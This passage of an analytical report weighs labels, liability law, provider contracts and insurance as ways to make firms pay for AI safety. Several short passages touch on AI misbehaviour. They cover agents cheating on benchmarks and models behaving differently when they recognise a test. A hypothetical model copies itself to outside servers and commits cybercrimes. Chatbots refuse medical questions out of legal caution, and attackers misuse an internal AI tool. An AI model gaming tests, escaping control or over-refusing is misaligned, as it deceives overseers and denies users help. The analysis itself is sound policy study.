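Governments have begun to run or regulate labels for connected devices:

- Singapore has had a scheme with four levels since 2020. The lowest requires basics such as unique passwords and software updates, and the upper two require tests by an independent laboratory. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers must meet its standards.
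- The European Union chose a minimum standard instead of a grade. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital parts, including software. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, and products that meet them will carry the same CE mark as toys and toasters.
- In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company it had chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025.

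A voluntary label shows buyers which products are better, but they can still buy the others. A minimum standard also protects strangers from the devices of people who don't care about security. Varian's consumer, who won't pay $20 to protect Microsoft, would ignore the label, but he couldn't buy a product that fell below the standard.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. Landymore (2026) summarises the company's account in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. In June, a Binance engineer tried to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In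 September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and an interview assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they used an engineer's computer to drain the funds.

Binance covered its customers' losses. It said it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that it had repaid users by early December and that its emergency fund was down to about $500 million. The final loss may be much smaller than $6.3 billion, because EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) describes roughly $3 billion of that as frozen.

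A company that expects to repay its customers has a strong reason to protect them, so externalities explain little of this failure. But Binance doesn't bear all the harm from the theft. As Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for North Korea's weapons programmes.

Experts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that only the use of the victim's own AI was new (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permissions. "None of it required a model," he said. In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) reports that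 other experts think the hackers may have used AI to research their targets and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this, despite the headline. In *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), Eric Schiffer treats the theft as the start of a wave of AI attacks.

Segal has the better evidence because he relies on the steps Binance disclosed. The other experts infer that AI was used from the attack's precision, which skilled people could also achieve. But an attack that doesn't need AI may still be cheaper with it. If AI lets criminals run a hundred fake interviews for the price of one, every company faces more attacks, including those that don't use AI. Landymore's headline overstates the case in a different way. The problem was that the engineer tried to install an AI tool and got something else, not that the company used AI-written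 code.

Sensible precautions can fail, so the theft doesn't prove that Binance had underpaid for security. But some measures that might have stopped it were very cheap. Segal says that opening the interview assignment on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, would have cost nothing and blocked that route entirely. He also suggests promising not to punish employees who report that they ran something suspicious while looking for another job. Otherwise, an engineer who suspects an attack has to choose between warning his employer and hiding his job search.

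A large company needs such precautions because one careless person can let an attacker in. If each of 50 engineers has a 1% chance a year of falling for a fake interview, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Training that halves each engineer's risk only lowers that to about 22%. Limiting what any one computer or internal AI tool can reach protects the company even when someone makes a mistake.

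### Why AI is harder to check than other software

Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input under the same conditions, so a tester who finds a flaw can show it to the vendor and later check that the repair worked. An AI model may handle a request well 99 times and badly the hundredth, so a buyer needs many trials to learn how often it fails. The lowest cheating rate for any agent on Gray Swan's tracker is 0.8%. A buyer who ran 100 trials of that agent would have about a 45% chance of seeing no cheating. To be 95% sure that the rate was below 1%, the buyer would need about 300 runs with no cheating. Running that many trials is practical for short coding tasks, but testing this way for failures that happen once in a million is not.

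More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Ordinary software can do this too. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but only because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the provider may not know how much the model's good results depend on this. A label based on those results could mislead buyers even if the provider and the laboratory were honest.

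Anderson and Moore describe another way to measure security: paying people to find flaws. If a provider offers $50,000 to anyone who can get past its classifier, and nobody claims the money in a year, buyers learn that an attack probably costs more than that, if capable people tried. This tests a safeguard against determined opponents, whose attempts don't have to look like a test. Rewards are less useful for an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong files, because the buyer wants to know how often that happens, and a claimed reward shows only that somebody can make it happen.

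## Liability for harm done by AI

Liability can make buyers care about the harm their AI agents do to strangers. If a court will make a company pay for that harm, preventing it saves the company money. Better tests would help buyers judge a safety feature, but would not make them care about harm to strangers.

In the first section's example, customers and strangers bear $6 million of the $10 million cost of an incident. If the company had to pay that share too, it would offer $66,500 for the safety feature instead of $26,600. That is still far below the social value of $190,000, because the company would still be impatient and doubtful.

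### Strict liability and negligence

The $66,500 figure is based on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the more common rule in American accident law, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually take reasonable care to mean every cost-justified precaution. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, defines such a precaution as one that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

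A negligence rule can raise the company's offer much further. Under strict liability, the feature only lowers the yearly chance of having to pay from 4% to 2%. Under negligence, a company that buys the feature escapes liability altogether, provided the court accepts the feature as reasonable care. That saves it 4% of $6 million, or $240,000 a year on average, even if the feature doesn't work. Avoiding some of its own losses adds $40,000, after allowing for its doubts about the feature. With the same discounting and present bias as before, the company would pay up to $186,200. At a price of $80,000, it would buy the feature under negligence but not under strict liability.

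A negligence rule works only if courts can tell which precautions are worthwhile, which is hard with a technology this new. Courts can also check whether a company bought a monitoring tool more easily than whether anyone read its alerts, so companies may buy tools that nobody uses. A careful company also doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so the rule gives it no reason to run fewer agents.

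### Companies too small to pay

A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because there is nothing more to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out what follows from this. The best level of care for society, x, minimises

x + p(x)ℓ

where x is measured by its cost, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and ℓ is the harm an accident does. Under strict liability, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets, y, are smaller than ℓ will instead minimise x + p(x)y. Such an injurer takes too little care, and one with very few assets takes none.

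If the company in the example has $5 million in assets, an incident would already cost it $4 million in repairs and lost business, so liability for the other $6 million means it can lose only $1 million more. Its offer rises from $26,600 to $33,250, half of what it would offer if it could pay in full.

Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a patient, well-informed company has an agent that could do $10 million of harm to strangers and none to the company itself, and the safety feature costs $150,000. Under strict liability, the company needs about $7.9 million in assets for the feature to be worth buying. Under negligence, it needs only about $4 million, because buying the feature removes its whole liability.

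A government could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but that would also keep out some that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was able and willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) also discusses this drawback. Governments can also make companies buy liability insurance, or they can extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the injurer. In AI, that party would often be the provider.

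Some companies may limit their liability by putting risky work in small firms. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that the number of small firms had grown in hazardous American industries, apparently because large companies were moving dangerous work into separate firms to protect themselves from lawsuits. A bank could similarly run its riskiest AI agents through a subsidiary with little money.

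### Hidden causes and late judgments

Victims also have to show who harmed them. If only one in four can prove that the company's agent caused the loss, the company counts the $6 million as $1.5 million, and its offer is about $36,600. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times the damages to those who prove it, if the company can afford to pay and the courts know how many victims could not prove it.

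If judgment comes five years after the incident, a company that discounts the future at an ordinary rate would lower its offer only from $66,500 to about $57,500. But a company that requires a return of 50% a year, as the manufacturing plants did with their energy audits, would cut its offer from about $66,700 to $31,900. The manager who decided against the feature may also have left by the time of the judgment.

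### What the providers' contracts promise

Standard contracts mostly prevent a deployer that has to pay for an accident from recovering the money from the company that made the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data. These limits apply even to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's current agreement, which took effect in January 2026, also has a 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

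All three companies in the table do promise to defend customers against outsiders' intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, but this promise (an indemnity) covers no other kind of claim. Such protection had become normal by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud lists the AI services its indemnity covers, including Gemini.

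| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on most claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services |
| Outsiders' claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Its inputs and data; use that breaks certain rules | Its applications and content; use that breaks the agreement (2025 version) | Its applications, among others |

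A customer that pays Anthropic $100,000 a year could therefore recover at most $100,000 after a $10 million accident, and probably less, because the contract would exclude much of the loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it, so a stranger harmed by a travel agency's chatbot can still try to sue the provider. But OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 required the agency to cover claims related to its application, and the cap did not apply to that obligation. The agency could recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI, but there was no limit on what it might owe OpenAI. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for supervising an AI agent and for what it does.

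These terms don't necessarily make AI less safe. In Tsoy's model, it doesn't matter which company is liable, because a deployer that bears the loss will pay the provider for precautions. But this only works if deployers know which model is safer and have enough money to be worth suing. A start-up with few assets has little to lose by accepting unlimited liability. The victim then bears the loss, even though the provider could have paid.

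The contracts do give customers one incentive to use safety features. OpenAI will not cover a copyright claim over its model's output if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant filter or safety feature. A customer that switches off an annoying filter therefore loses this protection immediately.

Providers could make a similar promise about accidents. Suppose a seller offers to pay $1 million if an incident happens while its safety feature is on, and charges an extra $30,000 a year for the promise. The promise costs the seller an average of $20,000 a year if the feature works and $40,000 if it does nothing. Only the seller of a working feature would make money, so a buyer could take the offer as evidence that the feature works. Once convinced, the company in the example would pay $53,200 for the feature and another $13,300 for the promised payment, even without any liability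 to outsiders. Sellers would hesitate to make this offer if they don't know how well their feature works or if they expect customers to become careless once covered.

### The law in Europe and North America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These presumptions partly solve the problem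 of hidden causes. Companies cannot exclude their liability through a contract with the injured person.

The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property and data that people use exclusively for work. If an AI agent deletes a business's customer records, the business has no claim under the directive. Neither does a customer who loses only money because of a chatbot's bad advice. In the worked example, perhaps a small part of the $6 million would qualify. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove a company's fault in other cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

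In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada negligent for wrong information given by a chatbot it had deployed on its website. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

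The principle is sound, but C$650 would not pay for much safety training. If a chatbot's errors cost 1,000 customers C$650 each and ten complained to the tribunal, the airline would owe C$6,500 for C$650,000 of harm. Most people won't pursue a claim this small, so liability works poorly for frequent small harms unless victims can sue together. Air Canada may well have lost more from the publicity than from the award.

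In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, Derek Mobley is suing the vendor of software that employers use to screen job applicants. He says he applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and he alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other older applicants to join the age claim. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. If this agency theory holds, a vendor could be liable to people with whom it has no contract, and a liability cap agreed with its customers would not limit what those people can claim.

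Some American states have taken a different route and sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The eight attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has ruled on the allegations.

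Suits over false safety claims could also help honest sellers, because buyers have more reason to believe a seller who would have to pay damages for exaggerating. If the company in the example faced full liability and trusted the feature completely, the offer would rise to $133,000, twice what liability achieves alone. However, sellers might respond by promising less, which would leave buyers no better informed.

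### Whether liability makes people more careful

The best evidence on liability comes from medicine. American soldiers cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but family members treated there can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine*. They used the closure of some base hospitals, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health. Spending on hospital care was about 5% lower when the patient could not sue. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview published as *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

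Doctors therefore respond to the threat of a lawsuit. The government pays the damages in this setting, so doctors may be protecting their professional records more than their money. Frakes and Gruber, who call their evidence suggestive, found no measurable harm to the patients who could not sue. The extra tests apparently protected doctors more than patients, although hospital data could miss a small benefit to patients.

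AI companies could practise their own version of defensive medicine. A company that fears a lawsuit over medical advice can train its chatbot to refuse most medical questions or to tell everyone to see a doctor. Users would notice the excessive refusals at once, but nobody would be much safer, and some people who can't get to a doctor would lose useful help.

Liability can also stop companies from selling a product. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants with DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, whose Teflon made up a tiny part of the implants' price. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers grew reluctant to sell materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, compared implants with other medical devices before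 and after this change. They found a large fall in new implant inventions but no significant effect on patents for the polymers.

DuPont's position was fairly similar to an AI provider's. It sold one general material for many uses it did not control, and its customers were too small to pay for their own mistakes. Extending liability to the supplier solves the judgment-proof problem in theory, but a supplier that earns little from a use may withdraw from it. An AI provider might refuse to serve hospitals, for example, but continue to serve advertising agencies. It could also investigate its customers or require safeguards, more easily than DuPont could, because it can often see how they use the model.

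*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) later examined lawsuits against leading medical device makers. After a lawsuit, both the sued company and its rivals in the same category introduced fewer new products. Other categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. This suggests that liability delays or discourages launches more than research.

Neither study shows that liability does more harm than good. Some of the implants that companies didn't develop might have been as dangerous as Vitek's, and a count of new products gives dangerous ones the same weight as good ones. There is strong evidence that liability changes what doctors and companies do, but much weaker evidence on whether those changes prevent injuries, which is the purpose of an AI safety feature.

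### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

Ordinary liability fails for the largest harms. If an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, more than any company is worth. If it killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who also uses the example of a million deaths, argues in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is even larger.

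Weil proposes making AI companies pay some of the damages for a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that when an AI system does a smaller harm that the company can pay for, courts should add punitive damages to the compensation to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, but the company ignores almost all of it. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a minor incident of the same kind, which would do $1 million of damage. If the company knows that a court would then add $1 billion in punitive damages, its expected payment rises by 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. This gives it roughly the right incentive to make the model safer before anything goes wrong.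 The company would also recover part of the cost through its prices, so even an accounting firm that puts no value on a biology classifier would help pay for it.

Weil would combine this with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. He also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. He was still arguing for all of these measures in a Harvard talk in February 2026.

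A commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, raised perhaps the most awkward objection, which is that the company in the example could save $100 million by preventing the minor incident and doing nothing about the disaster. This would remove the warning without reducing the danger. Weil agrees that this could happen, and answers that courts should award large punitive damages only for harms whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. An agent escaping its test environment might qualify, but a chatbot misquoting a refund policy would not.

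Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If a jury believed the chance was 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and expert witnesses could defend either estimate. Such an award could also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is 1,000 times. But in 1993 it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the harm could have been much greater. A legislature could settle some of these questions in advance, and would probably have to, since a company can't respond to a penalty it doesn't expect.

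Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for the courts, filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say. The choice between liability and regulation depends largely on whether developers or regulators know more. Liability leaves the precautions to the developer, which is an advantage if the developer understands its models better than any regulator could. A regulator can require a precaution even when the developer doubts that a court will ever make it pay damages.

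## Insurance for AI risks

Lawsuits come years after an accident, if they come at all, but an insurance premium is due every year, before anything has gone wrong. An insurer that can measure risk will charge a safer company less, so the company could save money now by reducing the risk of a distant and uncertain loss.

### What a lower premium is worth

In the first section's example, a company's AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing an incident that would cost the company $4 million. To break even, an insurer that covered this loss would charge $160,000 a year, ignoring its running costs. The safety feature lowers the chance to 2%, so the premium would fall to $80,000. The feature would then be worth $80,000 to the company, compared with $26,600 without insurance. Present bias would no longer matter, because the company would pay for the feature and save on the premium at the same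 time. Its doubts about whether the feature works wouldn't matter either, because it would get the discount even if the feature did nothing.

If the company were also liable for the other $6 million and insured that too, the feature would cut its premium from $400,000 to $200,000, making it worth $200,000 to the company. This exceeds the social value of $190,000 only because the social value discounts a saving that arrives at the end of the year. Liability without insurance raised the company's offer only to $66,500, so liability and insurance could work much better together.

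This depends on the insurer knowing what the feature does. An insurer that thought the feature had a 50% chance of doing nothing would cut the $160,000 premium by only $40,000. But an insurer with thousands of customers can learn about the feature by comparing their claims, while a single company learns almost nothing from ten years of its own claims.

Car insurance offers some evidence that this can work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became 30% safer still. But a device in a car can record hard braking, and an insurer of AI agents would need a sign of danger that is as easy to record.

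### Moral hazard, adverse selection and correlated losses

Insurance can also make customers careless because the insurer will pay for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer covers the whole $4 million and charges $160,000 whatever the company does, the company gains nothing from the safety feature and would pay nothing for it. Demand for the feature is therefore lower with insurance whose premium doesn't depend on safety than with no insurance. Insurers limit the problem with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays. With a $1 million deductible, the company would offer $6,650 for the feature.

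Adverse selection arises when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does. If half of all deployers have a 2% risk and half a 4% risk, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $120,000 a year. The safer ones expect to lose only $80,000, so many will go without insurance, and the insurer then has to charge the rest about $160,000. Trout points out that selection sometimes runs the other way, because anxious people buy insurance and overconfident people don't. That is better for the insurer's profits, but the customers who most need an insurer's discipline then go uninsured.

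Losses are correlated when a single cause hits many insured companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $4 million. If the incidents are unrelated, it can expect about 20 claims a year, or $80 million, and will almost never see more than 40. But if all 1,000 deployers rent the same model and every incident comes from a fault in that model, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $4 billion in a single year. The average is still $80 million a year, but the insurer has to keep $4 billion available and charge its customers for doing so.

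A fault can also multiply inside one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Insurers commonly use nine criteria to decide whether they can cover a new risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that generative AI fails three of them outright. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and customers know far more than insurers, who can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS considers this information gap the most fundamental of the three failures. Better information would reduce moral hazard and adverse selection, but it would not make 1,000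 deployers that use the same model less likely to fail together.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies used to have no wording on AI, so they covered many AI losses by default and at no extra charge. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording for much of American business insurance, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. Three of them modify commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage.

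| Form | What it removes, if the claim arises from generative AI | A claim it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A visitor is hurt because a shop followed AI-written safety instructions |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products sold or work finished | A wall built to an AI-drawn plan falls down a year later |

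The forms apply broadly. Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including computer code. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the whole job. However, a chatbot's bad advice falls mostly under errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from faulty work, rather than general liability insurance. Insurers have filed AI exclusions for some errors and omissions policies too.

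Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage has counted the filings nationwide. The company sells insurance to contractors, so it gains if they worry about their cover. By the end of July 2026, it had found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record shows that an insurer has filed to use an exclusion in one state, and the insurer may then attach it to thousands of policies or to none. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

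Insurers are nonetheless moving to exclude AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, W.R. Berkley and AIG among the large insurers that had filed exclusions by April. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to reporting by The Information cited by CSIS. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, says she expects insurers to start using the exclusion forms soon after filing them.

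### Whether exclusions make buyers more careful

Exclusions could increase demand for safety features. A deployer with silent cover at a flat premium has no financial reason to buy the feature in the example. Once the insurer excludes AI, the deployer bears its own loss again and would pay $26,600 for the feature. It might also buy a separate AI policy priced according to its safeguards.

But a company that hasn't noticed the exclusion will act as if it were still insured and pay nothing for the feature. If it has little money, its victims may also go uncompensated. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked. The article is tagged with the name of Testudo, which sells AI cover, so it is not a neutral source.

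Both effects probably occur, in different companies. A bank employs people to read its policies and will see the change at renewal. A builder with six employees may not, and may not think of the estimating program on his laptop as AI. When insurers excluded hacking from general policies, he could buy separate cyber insurance, but in August 2026 Rosanes found no AI policy approved by state regulators that would fill the new gap. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell, an insurer of small businesses, launched a separate policy for AI agents in November. A prominent warning on the renewal notice would cost insurers little and make the more hopeful outcome more likely.

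### Policies written for AI

The specialist market is small but growing. CFC, a London insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, according to CSIS. It extended the cover to its intellectual property policy in September, according to McGee (2026) in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. Trout names four start-ups that compete to insure AI or help others insure it: Armilla, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where he works.

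Some of these companies examine the AI before they cover it:

- Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgage applications. It evaluated the tool first.
- Armilla also tests a model in advance. It launched a policy in 2025 that pays if the model later performs well below the tested level.
- AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers subjects such as security and reliability. A company has to pass an audit to get a certificate.
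- Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

An insurer's willingness to cover a tool's performance is evidence of the tool's quality, as is the seller's promise to pay for accidents, discussed in the section on liability. But insurance works best as evidence for frequent errors that an insurer can count in a test, and a buyer would eventually notice many of those without the insurer.

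An audit is less convincing, because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that certifiers who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient. The main attraction of combining a standard with insurance is that a certifier that also pays the claims has a reason to be strict. It has less reason to be strict if it earns a commission and another insurer pays the claims.

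None of this yet shows that AI insurance rewards safety in the way the example requires. The best evidence would be a price list with lower premiums for companies that use a sandbox than for similar companies that don't, and claims records to justify the difference. Some insurers may already give discounts in private quotes, or on an expert's judgement. But a discount based on measured losses needs a long run of claims, and most of these policies are only a year or two old. By the calculation in the section on cars, detecting a fall from 4% to 2% in a single year would take about 2,200 deployers. Testudo has data on lawsuits, which it says grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a very small base, and a count of lawsuits doesn't show which safeguards would have prevented them.

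CSIS reports that the specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. This would easily cover the $10 million incident in the example, but it is far too little for a large provider. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

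### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data leaks for more than twenty years, and people disagree about whether it made customers more secure. Two favorable accounts offer little evidence. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes cyber insurance as a success in which companies with better safeguards pay lower premiums. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits insurers with spreading multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

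Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. Companies that apply for cover fill in long questionnaires, which may record that they use multi-factor authentication but not whether they set it up properly. Insurers that ask harder questions risk losing customers to rivals that don't. Insurers therefore set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security often gets no discount. Insurers also supply lawyers to manage a breach, and the lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victims sue. Without that record, the insurer can't use the claim to learn which safeguards work.

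Research from before ransomware changed the market supports this view. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham studied how insurers used new technology and data. Trout quotes their 2021 conclusion that the effect on insurers' behaviour was "minimal" and "largely symbolic".

Then criminals began locking companies' files and demanding ransoms on a much larger scale. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Many insurers now refuse to cover a company without multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. A requirement can be a stronger incentive than a discount, because a company that needs insurance to win a $500,000 contract will buy a safeguard that insurers require. But ransomware also gave companies their own reasons to improve security, so the spread of these measures doesn't show how much insurers contributed. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers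 often lack good evidence about which measures work. Comparing breaches at similar companies with and without insurance would help measure insurers' effect, but companies have not had to report most attacks.

Trout gives a more favourable account, based on insurers' finances. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out just 32% of what they collected in premiums. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and have since returned to earlier levels. This shows that insurers can set a sensible average price for a new and changing risk, but not that they made anyone safer, because an insurer can profit from careless customers by charging them all higher premiums.

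An AI insurance policy priced by revenue would repeat the problem. The company in the example would get no discount for the safety feature, so it would have no reason to buy the feature unless the insurer required it.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout accepts that insurance often fails to reduce harm, but argues that it succeeds when two conditions are met. Something must be distorting the company's incentives, since an insurer can't improve on precautions that are already right. The insurer must also do enough to make up for the moral hazard its own policy creates.

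He expects little benefit for accidents that hurt customers, such as faulty advice from a chatbot, because customers can already complain or leave. Insurance has more to offer against disasters that hurt outsiders. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He sees four main reasons why frontier AI companies would take too few precautions against such a disaster:

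- Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can use the results.
- The race for customers favours speed.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power.
- The founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident.

Inability to pay matters less in his analysis, at least for the largest companies. He assumes commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, and thinks Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that themselves. He was less sure about Anthropic, which then had sales of about $2 billion a year. Its sales reached $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, which strengthens this part of his argument.

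Whether an insurer would inspect its customers and study their risks depends on the customers, the type of risk and the law. A few large customers are cheaper to inspect than thousands of small ones, and an insurer that could lose billions has to study the risk before an accident happens. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. Frontier AI also has a small number of large companies, but it has almost no record of disasters, and the law on who would pay for one is unclear.

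Insurers have done reasonably well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely. Life insurers had models of epidemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had mostly not considered a pandemic, and lost heavily. Trout therefore wants insurers to search systematically for new kinds of AI disaster, though that would help only with dangers somebody can imagine.

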